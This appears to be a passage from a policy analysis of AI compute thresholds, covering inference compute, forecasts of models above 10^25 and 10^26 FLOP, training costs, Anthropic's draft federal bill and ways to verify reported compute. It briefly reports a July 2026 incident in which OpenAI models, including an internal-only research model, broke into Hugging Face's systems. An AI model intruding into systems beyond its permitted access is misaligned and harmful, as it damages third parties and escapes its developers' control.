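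Compute thresholds may regain some accuracy as reinforcement learning grows. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, and expected it could soon make up most of the total. Both the EU and California count training after the main run, so a developer who uses a lot of compute there will cross the threshold sooner. Thresholds are least accurate when a small amount of extra training greatly improves a model just below the threshold. Regulators could see how common this is if developers reported compute for each training stage and tested models before and after reinforcement learning.

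### Computation at the time of use

A developer or customer can also improve a finished model's answers by using more inference compute, either to let the model reason for longer or to have it try a problem many times and pick the best attempt.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rough exchange rate. Earlier studies found that ten times more inference compute often improves results as much as three to ten times more pre-training. He suggests adding the two on a scale of powers of ten:

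effective power of ten = power of ten of pre-training + 0.7 × powers of ten of extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute has an effective compute of about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, since the exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Its actual training compute would be far below the EU threshold, but its effective compute would be above California's.

Ord describes limits to this rule. Extra inference helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and with long tasks that need methodical work. Many techniques also stop improving results beyond a certain amount of compute. But laboratories were already raising that limit in early 2025, when OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

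Cost limits how widely people can use large amounts of inference compute. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that uses 10,000 times the computation costs $100. Few people would pay that for a recipe, but it is cheap for a criminal who needs one working cyberattack. A regulator concerned with rare, severe misuse should therefore worry about inference compute more than its average use would suggest.

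*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) compares the EU threshold, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice for frontier AI, and finds that none of them accounts for inference compute. Ansari gives the example of an ability that would normally require 10^26 FLOP of training but might need only 10^24 with enough repeated sampling and long reasoning. By Ord's rule, making up the difference would take about 700 times the usual inference compute.

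This criticism is right about the thresholds but would be too harsh if applied to the whole EU AI Act, since Annex XIII lets the Commission consider a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Ansari also calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". Few defenders of thresholds claim that it does, because a first filter only needs compute and capability to be reasonably correlated. Ansari agrees that training compute is still useful for initial screening and proposes adding controls on how people use models.

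Most of the paper classifies 20 such controls, which monitor, verify or restrict AI while it runs. Major providers already use the technology behind 15 of them. None would be adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove the controls inside it. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of them and agreed on five.

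Lawmakers could add inference compute to the threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including it in any measure of performance. Ord thinks this would be difficult, because the same model would move above and below the threshold depending on how a customer used it. He suggests a possible alternative that covers models above 10^26 FLOP, plus any model above about 10^24 FLOP that its developer has trained to benefit from long reasoning. That would cover models like DeepSeek's, but it would make the boundary less clear.

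Developers can also use inference compute during training, by letting a model think for a long time, keeping its best work, and training the next model on the results. Google DeepMind used a loop of this kind to train AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. The EU threshold works better in this case, because the Commission counts the compute a developer uses to generate its own training data. How badly inference undermines thresholds therefore depends on whether it happens before release or when customers use the model.

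Testers could measure the problem by running each model on tests of dangerous abilities with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times its normal inference compute. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP matched one trained with 10^26 FLOP on one of these abilities, at a price an attacker could afford, the threshold would be a poor filter for that ability.

### Whether compute still picks out the leaders

Defenders of thresholds can accept nearly all of this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better efficiency. The "access effect" lets more developers afford an existing capability. The "performance effect" gives every developer more capability for the same money, so the biggest spenders stay ahead. New dangers would appear first in the largest training runs and spread to cheaper models later. On this view, compute still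 shows which models to watch, even though 10^25 FLOP no longer marks a fixed level of capability.

The argument works if efficiency improves by about the same factor for everyone. Suppose company A trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and company B trains one with 10^25. If both become ten times more efficient, A is still ahead by a factor of five. If only B discovers the improvement, B is ahead by a factor of two. So compute identifies the leaders only when companies differ more in compute than in efficiency.

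Among the models that Mertens and colleagues studied, one near the top of the compute range used 1,321 times as much as one near the bottom, far more than the 41-fold differences in efficiency within companies. A threshold can therefore separate a frontier model from a student project. But the leading models are much closer to each other in compute, so differences in efficiency can easily change their order in capability. Compute also seems to make less difference among large models. Ten times the compute raised a score of 50% to about 61% in the larger half of the major developers' models, compared with 75% in the smaller half.

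Defenders of compute thresholds can point to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which reports that some algorithmic improvements increase efficiency more in larger training runs. The modern Transformer design was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, developers using the most compute gain most from new methods, which would widen their lead. However, the researchers ran only small experiments and had to extrapolate about five powers of ten to reach 10^23 FLOP.

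Recent models give mixed evidence that training compute predicts capability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from the GPT-4 era, argued that the leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute. That stopped being true of OpenAI's models in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on further training a smaller model after pre-training. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to the earlier pattern. In February 2026, it observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

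The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. If two models are both above a threshold, it still covers them both even if compute ranks them in the wrong order.

Nobody outside the companies can say how well training compute ranks the leading models of late 2026, because most of the compute totals are secret. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found the expected upward trend but had to leave out many of the best models, including o1, for lack of compute estimates. Even if the totals were public, the ranking of models would depend on which capability is measured. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's general index of capabilities with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 led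 Astra by 167 to 164. Each model has only one total for training compute, so no ranking by compute could match both results.

A strong correlation between compute and general capability can mislead because, as Epoch AI points out, capability also correlates with release date. Newer models tend to be both larger and better made, so comparing models from 2023 and 2026 will make compute look like a good predictor even if it can't rank models released in the same year.

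The European Commission is in a better position than any researcher to settle whether training compute still predicts capability, because every developer of a general-purpose model must record the compute used to train it and supply the figure on request. The Commission's AI Office could take the models released within the same six months and count how many of the ten most capable are also among the ten trained with the most compute. Compute would be a good filter if nine models were on both lists, but if only five were, it would miss half of the models the Office most wants to see.

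### From capability to risk

Suppose compute did rank models perfectly by capability. A regulator would still need to know how dangerous each one was, and much of that depends on things outside the training run. A simple formula for misuse shows where they come in:

extra successful attacks per year = n × s × (p₁ − p₀)

Here n is the number of would-be attackers who try to use the model, and s is the share who get past its safeguards. The chance that an attack succeeds is p₁ with the model's help and p₀ without it. Compute mainly affects p₁.

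Suppose 200 people a year try to use a model for an attack, and its help would raise their chance of success from 1% to 3%. If safeguards keep 95% of them from getting that help, the model adds an average of 0.2 successful attacks a year. If anyone can download the model and strip out the safeguards, it adds 4, which is 20 times as many for the same training compute.

The number of people who use a model matters for the same reason, and also because wide use can cause subtler harms, such as political bias. Inference compute can limit this number. Ord points out that if a new ability needs 100 times more computation per answer, the developer's chips can run only 1% as many copies at first, so fewer people can use the ability straight away, whether to help or to harm. Stealing such a model is also less useful, because the thief still has to pay for the computation.

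Society's defences change as well. Heim and Koessler note that risk depends heavily on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. A model that finds software flaws is dangerous when only attackers have it, but much less so after companies have used it to fix their own systems. Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may be different, because defenders there could struggle even with better models.

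The access effect creates another problem for thresholds, because the danger from an ability could be greatest after the compute needed to produce it has fallen below the threshold. The first company to develop a dangerous ability will probably be large, with safeguards and regulatory oversight, but some of the smaller developers who reproduce it later may release it without safeguards.

Greater capability can also make a model safer in some respects. Heim and Koessler note that better models tend to be more accurate and harder to trick, which reduces the risk of accidental failure. But more people may rely on a better model, so each failure can do more damage, and they say there is too little data to tell which effect is larger.

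Training compute most clearly fails to predict risk in narrow models. A model trained on genetic or protein sequences might help someone design a dangerous organism, even though it took far less compute to train than a chatbot. The revoked US executive order set a separate threshold for such models, but neither California nor New York adopted it. Lowering the EU's threshold would not necessarily cover them, because a model that does only one thing may not count as general-purpose.

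Controlled trials could provide better evidence on misuse. Researchers could give volunteers a harmless laboratory task that requires the same skills as a dangerous one, and let some use a model while others use only a search engine. The difference in their success rates estimates p₁ − p₀. Repeating the trial with models of very different training compute would show how closely the danger follows compute, and running it with safeguards on and off would show how much they reduce the danger. For biological tools, researchers could compare a specialised model at 10^23 FLOP with a general one at 10^26. If the specialised model helped the volunteers more, no single compute threshold could rank the two correctly by risk.

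## Which models 10^25 and 10^26 catch, and who bears the cost

When a regulator uses training compute as a first filter, the threshold it chooses determines how many models officials have to examine and which companies pay for the extra testing and security. There is little public evidence on how many models exceed a given threshold, because most leading developers keep their training compute secret.

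### The models above each threshold

The fullest public list comes from Epoch AI, which had found 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP by about mid-2025. The oldest is OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, so the count went from zero to 33 in just over two years. Twelve developers trained these models, and three of them trained 19 of the 33.

| Developer | Models at or above 10^25 | Highest estimate (FLOP) |
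|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| NVIDIA, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco | 1 each | 2.5 × 10^25 |

The list gives no figure for eight of the OpenAI and Google models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI includes them because they perform well and their developers had enough chips.

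Only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 on the list. The figure for Opus 4 is speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may fall below the Californian threshold. GPT-4.5's compute is even more uncertain. Its estimate here is 6.4 × 10^25, but Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27, some 60 times higher.

When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's compute directly, Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to score for models whose compute is known, then uses that curve to estimate the new model's compute. Its researchers tested the method by hiding the true figure for each known model in turn, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24,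 which would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold of 10^25.

Errors of that size matter because many models are close to 10^25. Six of the 33 have estimates of 1.2 × 10^25 or less, and Epoch AI's researchers name another 22 that are probably below the threshold but might not be. The true count for mid-2025 could plausibly have been from the high twenties to the mid-fifties.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) reported that Epoch AI's count of models above 10^25 had jumped from 12 on 20 April to more than 30 on 2 May. Developers did not release 18 such models in 12 days. The higher figure almost certainly refers to the list of 33, which was already about a year old. The origin of the 12 is unclear, but the list includes 12 developers, so somebody may have confused developers with models. The article also says that frontier training compute was growing 44-fold a year,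 while Epoch AI puts the growth at about fivefold.

Neither figure is a count for December 2026, and no reliable public count appears to exist. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The European Commission should have better information from the notices that developers must send it.

### Forecasts to 2028 and 2030

Without a current count, the best guide is a pair of forecasts from spring 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts with the largest training run expected each year, which depends on how much a developer invests in chips, how much computation a dollar buys and how long training lasts. It then distributes the year's other models below that maximum in roughly the pattern of 2010 to 2024, when a few models used nearly as much compute as the largest and most used far less. The forecast is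 the number of models above 10^26.

The result depends heavily on three assumptions, so the study includes a conservative and an aggressive scenario as well as its median:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest chip cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models using over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
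| Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

These forecasts include only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited or set a record on a benchmark. They also count a model and its later versions as one, as with DeepSeek-V3 and the R1 model built on it. These omissions barely change the count near the frontier but change it a great deal far below, where only 156 of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2025 were notable.

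Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, instead estimated the total computing power that would be available for AI, took the share for training, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to trends from 2017 to 2023. Their 90% intervals for the number of models at the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

The two forecasts agree fairly well. Epoch AI's median count rises from 30 at the start of 2027 to 235 three years later, roughly doubling each year. If that growth were steady, the count would reach about 120 by the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval. But both teams extrapolated from similar trends, so their forecasts could easily be wrong in the same way.

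The lower end of Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 looks easy to reach. Starting from 33 models in mid-2025, developers would need to add about 20 a year. They had averaged about 15 a year since GPT-4, and chips have become cheaper and more plentiful. Reaching the upper end would require nearly 80 a year.

The forecasts for 10^26 are harder to judge. In the median scenario, about ten models would exceed that threshold by the start of 2026. The Epoch AI estimates described above put only Grok-3, Grok 4 and perhaps Opus 4 over it, though GPT-4.5 would also exceed it if the much higher outside estimate is right. The gap may be mostly due to developers keeping their training compute secret. Growth may also have been slower than expected, since developers spent much of 2025 improving models by means other than larger pre-training runs.

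### A fixed threshold or a moving one

A fixed threshold catches more models every year as long as training runs keep growing. Kumar and Manning also tested thresholds that move with the largest run:

threshold = compute of the largest run so far / 10^k

If k is 1, the law covers every new model trained with at least a tenth of the leader's compute. With a largest run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and fivefold growth over the following year, the thresholds would be:

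| k | Share of the largest run | Threshold now | Threshold a year later | New models caught per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About a third | 1.6 × 10^26 | 7.9 × 10^26 | 7 |
| 1 | A tenth | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 15 |
| 1.5 | About a thirtieth | 1.6 × 10^25 | 7.9 × 10^25 | 21 to 22 |

The last column gives Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, which stay roughly level from year to year but have wide intervals. A regulator with enough staff to examine 15 new models a year could therefore choose k = 1 and expect a similar workload later. Fifteen is also within the range of 10 to 20 leading models that Erben and colleagues want the EU to cover.

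But 15 new models a year add up to 60 in four years, so the class stays the same size only if old models leave it. An old model does not become safer when a rival trains a larger one.

A moving threshold also makes each developer's duties depend on its competitors' training runs. Suppose a company plans a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP when the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a rival finishes a run of 10^27 first, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the company's model is exempt. One enormous run could exempt nearly every other new model from the stricter duties. A regulator could reduce both problems by announcing a threshold each January, based on the compute that developers had reported in confidence, and keeping it for the year.

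### What a training run costs

Defenders of compute thresholds say that a high number spares small developers because they can't afford to reach it. The rental cost of a run is easy to estimate. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about what an H100 achieves at 40% utilisation, needs this many hours to reach the EU threshold:

10^25 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

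At $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 costs about $14 million. A run of 10^26 takes ten times as many hours and costs about $139 million. Each extra dollar per hour adds $7 million to the cost of the smaller run and $69 million to that of the larger one.

These sums seem realistic for 2024 models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that its training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $50 million by this method.

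The same runs are probably cheaper now. If the price of computation has kept halving every 2.1 years since mid-2024, the trend Heim and Koessler used, 10^25 FLOP costs about $6 million at the end of 2026 and 10^26 FLOP about $63 million. Actual chip rental prices could be higher because demand has also grown quickly. Training in a number format with half the precision would roughly halve either cost. These figures exclude staff, data and failed experiments.

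These amounts are small for the largest companies, which now spend far more on computing than a run at either threshold costs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $110 million a day. That would pay for a $14 million run in about three hours and a $139 million run in a little over a day, though most of the money goes on other things, including answering customers' requests.

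Thresholds therefore still mostly spare small developers at 10^26, but that is increasingly doubtful at 10^25. A university department would struggle to find $6 million for one run, but a start-up that has raised $50 million could do it. As computation gets cheaper, compliance also becomes a larger share of a project's cost. If preparing for the stricter duties costs $4 million, as in the earlier example, it adds less than a third to the cost of a $14 million run but about two-thirds to that of a $6 million one.

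### Raising the EU's number

France and Germany lobbied before the AI Act became law to keep Mistral and Aleph Alpha below the threshold, according to the account Ebers relies on. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Mistral soon passed 10^25 FLOP anyway, using 1.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2.

Erben and colleagues later gave the Commission a less partisan reason to raise the threshold to 10^26, namely the AI Office's limited capacity. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate on the mid-2025 list, a threshold of 2 × 10^25 would have excluded nine, including Mistral Large and both Inflection models, but also Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Mistral Large 2 would have stayed just above it. A threshold of 10^26 would have excluded 23 of the 25, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

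An increase to 10^26 in 2025 would thus have gone too far by the study's standard, leaving perhaps a handful of models instead of its target of 10 to 20. Under Epoch AI's median forecast, the same threshold would cover about ten models at the start of 2026 and about 30 at the start of 2027. One increase would match the AI Office's capacity for a year or so, and then the Commission would have to raise the threshold again.

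The main argument against raising the threshold is that algorithmic efficiency keeps improving. If training with 10^25 FLOP now produces the capabilities that took 10^26 a year or two ago, a higher threshold would exempt models as capable as some the law used to cover.

The Commission left the threshold unchanged in its July 2025 guidelines and has not changed it since. Waiting has some merit, because the Commission has had enforcement powers only since August and will soon have developers' own compute figures in place of outside estimates. But more models cross the threshold every month, and their smaller developers have to prepare for duties that the Commission may later decide are unnecessary for them.

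LawAI, a legal research institute, advised California's expert group on the same problem of keeping a number current. It recommended stating the law's purpose in the text, reviewing the definition periodically, and naming a body with the expertise and information to update it. EU law authorizes a body to change the number but sets no deadline for reconsidering it.

### Anthropic's bill and Sacks's objection

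In the United States, the dispute is about lowering the threshold to 10^25. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a federal law for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four dangers (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research), publish the results, and hire an independent evaluator.

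On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bill contained the 10^25 threshold and a $500 million revenue test. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

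David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked the threshold the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable if applied only to true frontier companies. On 30 November, after Amodei had again asked Congress for federal rules, Sacks added that the leading models were at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the 10^25 threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that large laboratories could afford compliance more easily than smaller rivals.

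Sacks is about right on the size of the gap. Training Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI, took about 50 times as much compute as the proposed threshold, and another year of fivefold growth would take the largest runs well past 10^27 FLOP. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP is no longer at the frontier in training compute.

His point about fixed costs is also sound in general. A compliance cost of $5 million a year is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 25% for one that earns $20 million. But the framework would exempt the second company, and most start-ups, however much compute they used, because it covers only developers that meet both the compute test and the size test.

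Mid-sized companies have the most reason to complain. Suppose a software firm earns $600 million a year from AI products and trains its own coding model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of about $28 million. It would have the same duties as the leading laboratories, though its model used a fiftieth of the compute theirs did. More firms will be in this position as AI revenue grows, which gives some support to Sacks's "eventually". "Most of Silicon Valley" still seems a large exaggeration, because few software firms train models of that size when they can rent better ones.

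The two sides also want the threshold to do different things. Sacks wants it to identify the leaders, so he thinks a number far below them must be wrong. Anthropic bases its number on how much training it thinks a potentially dangerous model requires. It says this amount may fall and that a capability threshold may be needed later. On that view, the size of the largest run doesn't matter, because a model 100 times smaller than the leaders could still help someone build a weapon.

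Anthropic's own evidence of danger, however, comes from the frontier. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that found thousands of serious flaws in software, including in every major operating system and browser. That doesn't show that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could do the same. The better argument for the lower threshold is that such abilities spread quickly. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight model for cyberattack and defence tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind the closed models. At 10^25, the law probably catches many harmless models now, but it would already apply when cheaper models became dangerous.

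The bill would also change which threshold applies in the states. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the bill would override frontier laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both set at 10^26. More models might come under the law, but the government would find it hard to stop any of them. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

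Advocates of stricter rules therefore attacked the bill from the other side, objecting less to the threshold than to the obstacles to blocking a model and the lack of any licence for evaluators. Hashim also criticises the bill's rigidity, since only Congress could strengthen the rules. Anthropic had proposed in June that an agency review the coverage criteria at least once a year. A fixed number needs that review more than any other part of the law. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, describing the text as a translation of the framework that left out some of what the company wants.

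### Judging the company instead of the model

A law could apply to companies based on their size or spending instead of the compute used to train a particular model. A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that frontier rules should apply to a developer once its annual spending on AI research or on compute passes a certain amount. The rules would then mostly cover the company's procedures and activities, and tests of particular models and uses would play a smaller role.

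A spending test fits many of the duties better. A company protects its computers from theft as a whole, not one model at a time, and it can use an unreleased model in its own research. A large developer also could not escape a spending test, as it could a compute threshold, by distilling a small model from a big one or by shifting its budget from training to long reasoning. Officials could check the spending figure against audited accounts, although they would need rules on what counts as AI research and on how to combine the spending of affiliated companies.

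Spending is a better test than revenue for a company that has not started selling, because it might train a very powerful model with investors' money and use it only internally. Revenue mainly indicates whether a company can afford to comply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the proposed Great American AI Act would require some minimum revenue for a company to count as a frontier developer. California, by contrast, uses revenue only to decide which frontier developers have the heavier duties.

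Where the amounts are high, a test of company size leaves gaps of its own. At $2 an hour, $1 billion buys 500 million chip-hours, enough for about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. A start-up with no revenue and a research budget of $900 million could therefore match Grok 4's training compute for about $700 million and stay outside the scope of Anthropic's framework. Assuming that each company below sells its model in both the EU and California, the tests would sort them as follows:

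| Company | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, $20 million revenue, model at 2 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties, unless it rebuts the presumption | None | None |
| Start-up, no revenue, $900 million research budget, model at 5 × 10^26 | Systemic-risk duties, unless it rebuts the presumption | Reporting duties only | None |
| Software firm, $600 million AI revenue, model at 2 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties, unless it rebuts the presumption | None | Full duties |
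| Leading laboratory, $10 billion AI revenue, model at 10^27 | Systemic-risk duties, unless it rebuts the presumption | Full duties | Full duties |
| Start-up, $20 million revenue, distilled model at 5 × 10^24 | None, unless the Commission designates the model | None | None |

The EU puts the heaviest burden on the small start-up in the first row, which California and Anthropic would both exempt. The worst mistake in Anthropic's framework is in the second row, where the size test exempts a company that has trained one of the largest models in the world. Covering every developer above 10^26 and applying the size test only between 10^25 and 10^26 would correct this without adding duties for the small start-up.

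## When each indicator can be known and checked, and how laws combine them

A company's accounts show its revenue and spending months later, but a regulator that wants to influence a training run has to know about the run before it starts. Compute, capability, use and autonomy also become known at different times, and different people hold the evidence for each. A law that combines these indicators has to account for both differences.

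### One model from planning to use

Suppose a developer plans to start training a model on 1 March 2027. In June 2026 it reserves the chips, which sets an upper limit on the compute it can use. By the end of the year it has chosen to train 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In February it tests the design on small models, and shortly before 1 March it commits about 11,400 H100 chips to the run for four months. By then it can be almost certain that the model will exceed the EU's threshold.

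Erben and colleagues want the developer to notify the regulator at that point, but they give inconsistent timings for it, ranging from a few days to four weeks before training. A few days would be too short for officials to discuss how the developer will protect the model from theft, though four weeks might be enough.

An early notice could also include some evidence about capability. Regulators could ask the developer for the size of the cluster, the planned length of the run, and a prediction of how the model will perform on particular tests. If the predictions turned out badly wrong, regulators could impose extra requirements, since the developer evidently did not understand what it was building.

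Training ends around 1 July. Testers can examine partly trained copies before then, but the developer still has to teach the model to follow instructions and reason, which can greatly change its abilities. The most useful results therefore arrive in July and August, shortly before a September release.

In the EU, companies that build products on the model must state each product's intended purpose before selling it, so officials can read about planned uses in September. Actual uses emerge later. In October a software firm uses the model to build a coding agent that asks for approval every 20 actions, and in November an employee of one of the firm's customers switches the approvals off. In February the developer already had a good estimate of the model's training compute, but nobody could have measured the agent's autonomy.

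This timetable is based on a single training run with a clear start. Some developers may move to continuous training, in which compute builds up as they keep updating the same model. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer should notify the regulator when it commits to a programme it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

### Models that stay inside the company

The developer might instead cancel the September release and use the model only for its own research. It would still know the training compute and could test the model, but outsiders would have no customers, advertising or user numbers to examine.

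In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident" and argues that companies can't assume the EU AI Act exempts models they never release.

The text of the Act supports arguments both for and against covering a general-purpose model that its developer uses only internally. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies "placing on the market" such models. For AI systems, it also mentions "putting into service", which includes a company's own use. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, notes that a developer could use this difference to argue that internal use of a model is outside the law. But Article 2(8) exempts research,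 testing and development only until the model is placed on the market or put into service. Apollo Research reads this exemption as covering work done before any deployment, internal or external.

According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the European Commission's guidelines count some internal use of a model as placing it on the market. The guidelines' examples include use in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A laboratory whose unreleased model wrote most of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe would probably fit the first description. A laboratory that used an unreleased model to rank its European job applicants would fit the second.

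The hardest case is a model used only to run experiments for the next model. The developer can call this research. A regulator could reply that the next model is the product and that the internal model is essential for making it. This argument gets stronger as internal models do more of the work, but "essential" is hard to justify if the staff could have done the same experiments more slowly.

Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission also considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, and the duties to apply from then on. This brings the training period under the Act if the developer plans to sell the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) likewise reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Two identical models could therefore have a different legal status during training if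 only one developer plans to sell. Officials can't see a developer's plans from outside, and those plans can change at any time.

California's SB 53 avoids most of this uncertainty. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it later sells the model. Large frontier developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and regularly send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But a developer has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a model.

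### Checking training compute

A developer knows its own training compute, but a regulator has to decide whether to believe the figure it reports. Erben and colleagues would require developers to provide both a parameter-based and a hardware-based estimate. These can differ by a factor of two even when the developer is honest, but a difference of more than a factor of ten would suggest that the developer had broken the rules.

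Officials could make a third estimate from electricity use, which developers must already document. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. The 11,400 chips in the example would therefore use about 47 gigawatt-hours in four months. If the developer reported 5 gigawatt-hours, at least one of its figures would be wrong.

These comparisons work best for catching careless reports. All the figures come from the developer, so they can agree with each other and still be false. The comparisons also cannot settle which side of the threshold a model falls on if it is close. When honest estimates vary by a factor of two, the true figure for a model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could well be above 10^25. Logs from every chip would be better evidence, but in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every half hour, so the study suggests that regulators accept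 averages for the whole run.

Cloud companies' records are more independent, but they mainly show the most compute a customer could have used. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the EU AI Act gives officials a right to the records. Some large developers also own their data centres or have close ties to the companies that do. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud company for records to prove that they have complied.

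Finding a training run that nobody has declared is harder. Regulators could map large computing clusters using company announcements, chip sales, satellite images and power use. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster reaches 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in about 29. A map would therefore show who could cross the threshold, but not whether they had, because they might be using the chips to run existing models for customers.

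*프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) reports that New York has begun registering the companies that its RAISE Act will cover from January. This simpler step at least lets officials know which companies to ask. The article also describes plans in Australia for a law requiring risk assessments and incident reports.

Regulators could also look for models that perform much better than their declared compute would predict. This would flag false reports, but it would also flag honest developers with efficient methods, such as DeepSeek. Flagging those developers would still be useful, because a compute threshold misses capable models trained with little compute.

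Employees can reveal things that comparing figures would not, such as an undeclared training run or a dangerous model in internal use. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office now has the whistleblower tool that Mätzler describes. Researchers have also proposed chips that record their own activity for inspectors, but the technology isn't ready, and chipmakers and governments around the world would need to cooperate.

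Any fixed threshold gives developers near it a reason to stay below it, whether it is based on compute, test scores, revenue or actions. Checking models just below the threshold is therefore more valuable than checking models far above it.

### Checking the other indicators

Officials with access to a model can repeat a capability test themselves, which they can't do with a training run. But a low score may only reflect weak testing, and the version they test may differ from the one customers use.

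Intended use is easy to check from instructions and advertisements, because they are written for customers to read. Actual use and autonomy depend on what thousands of customers do, and most of the evidence is in their records.

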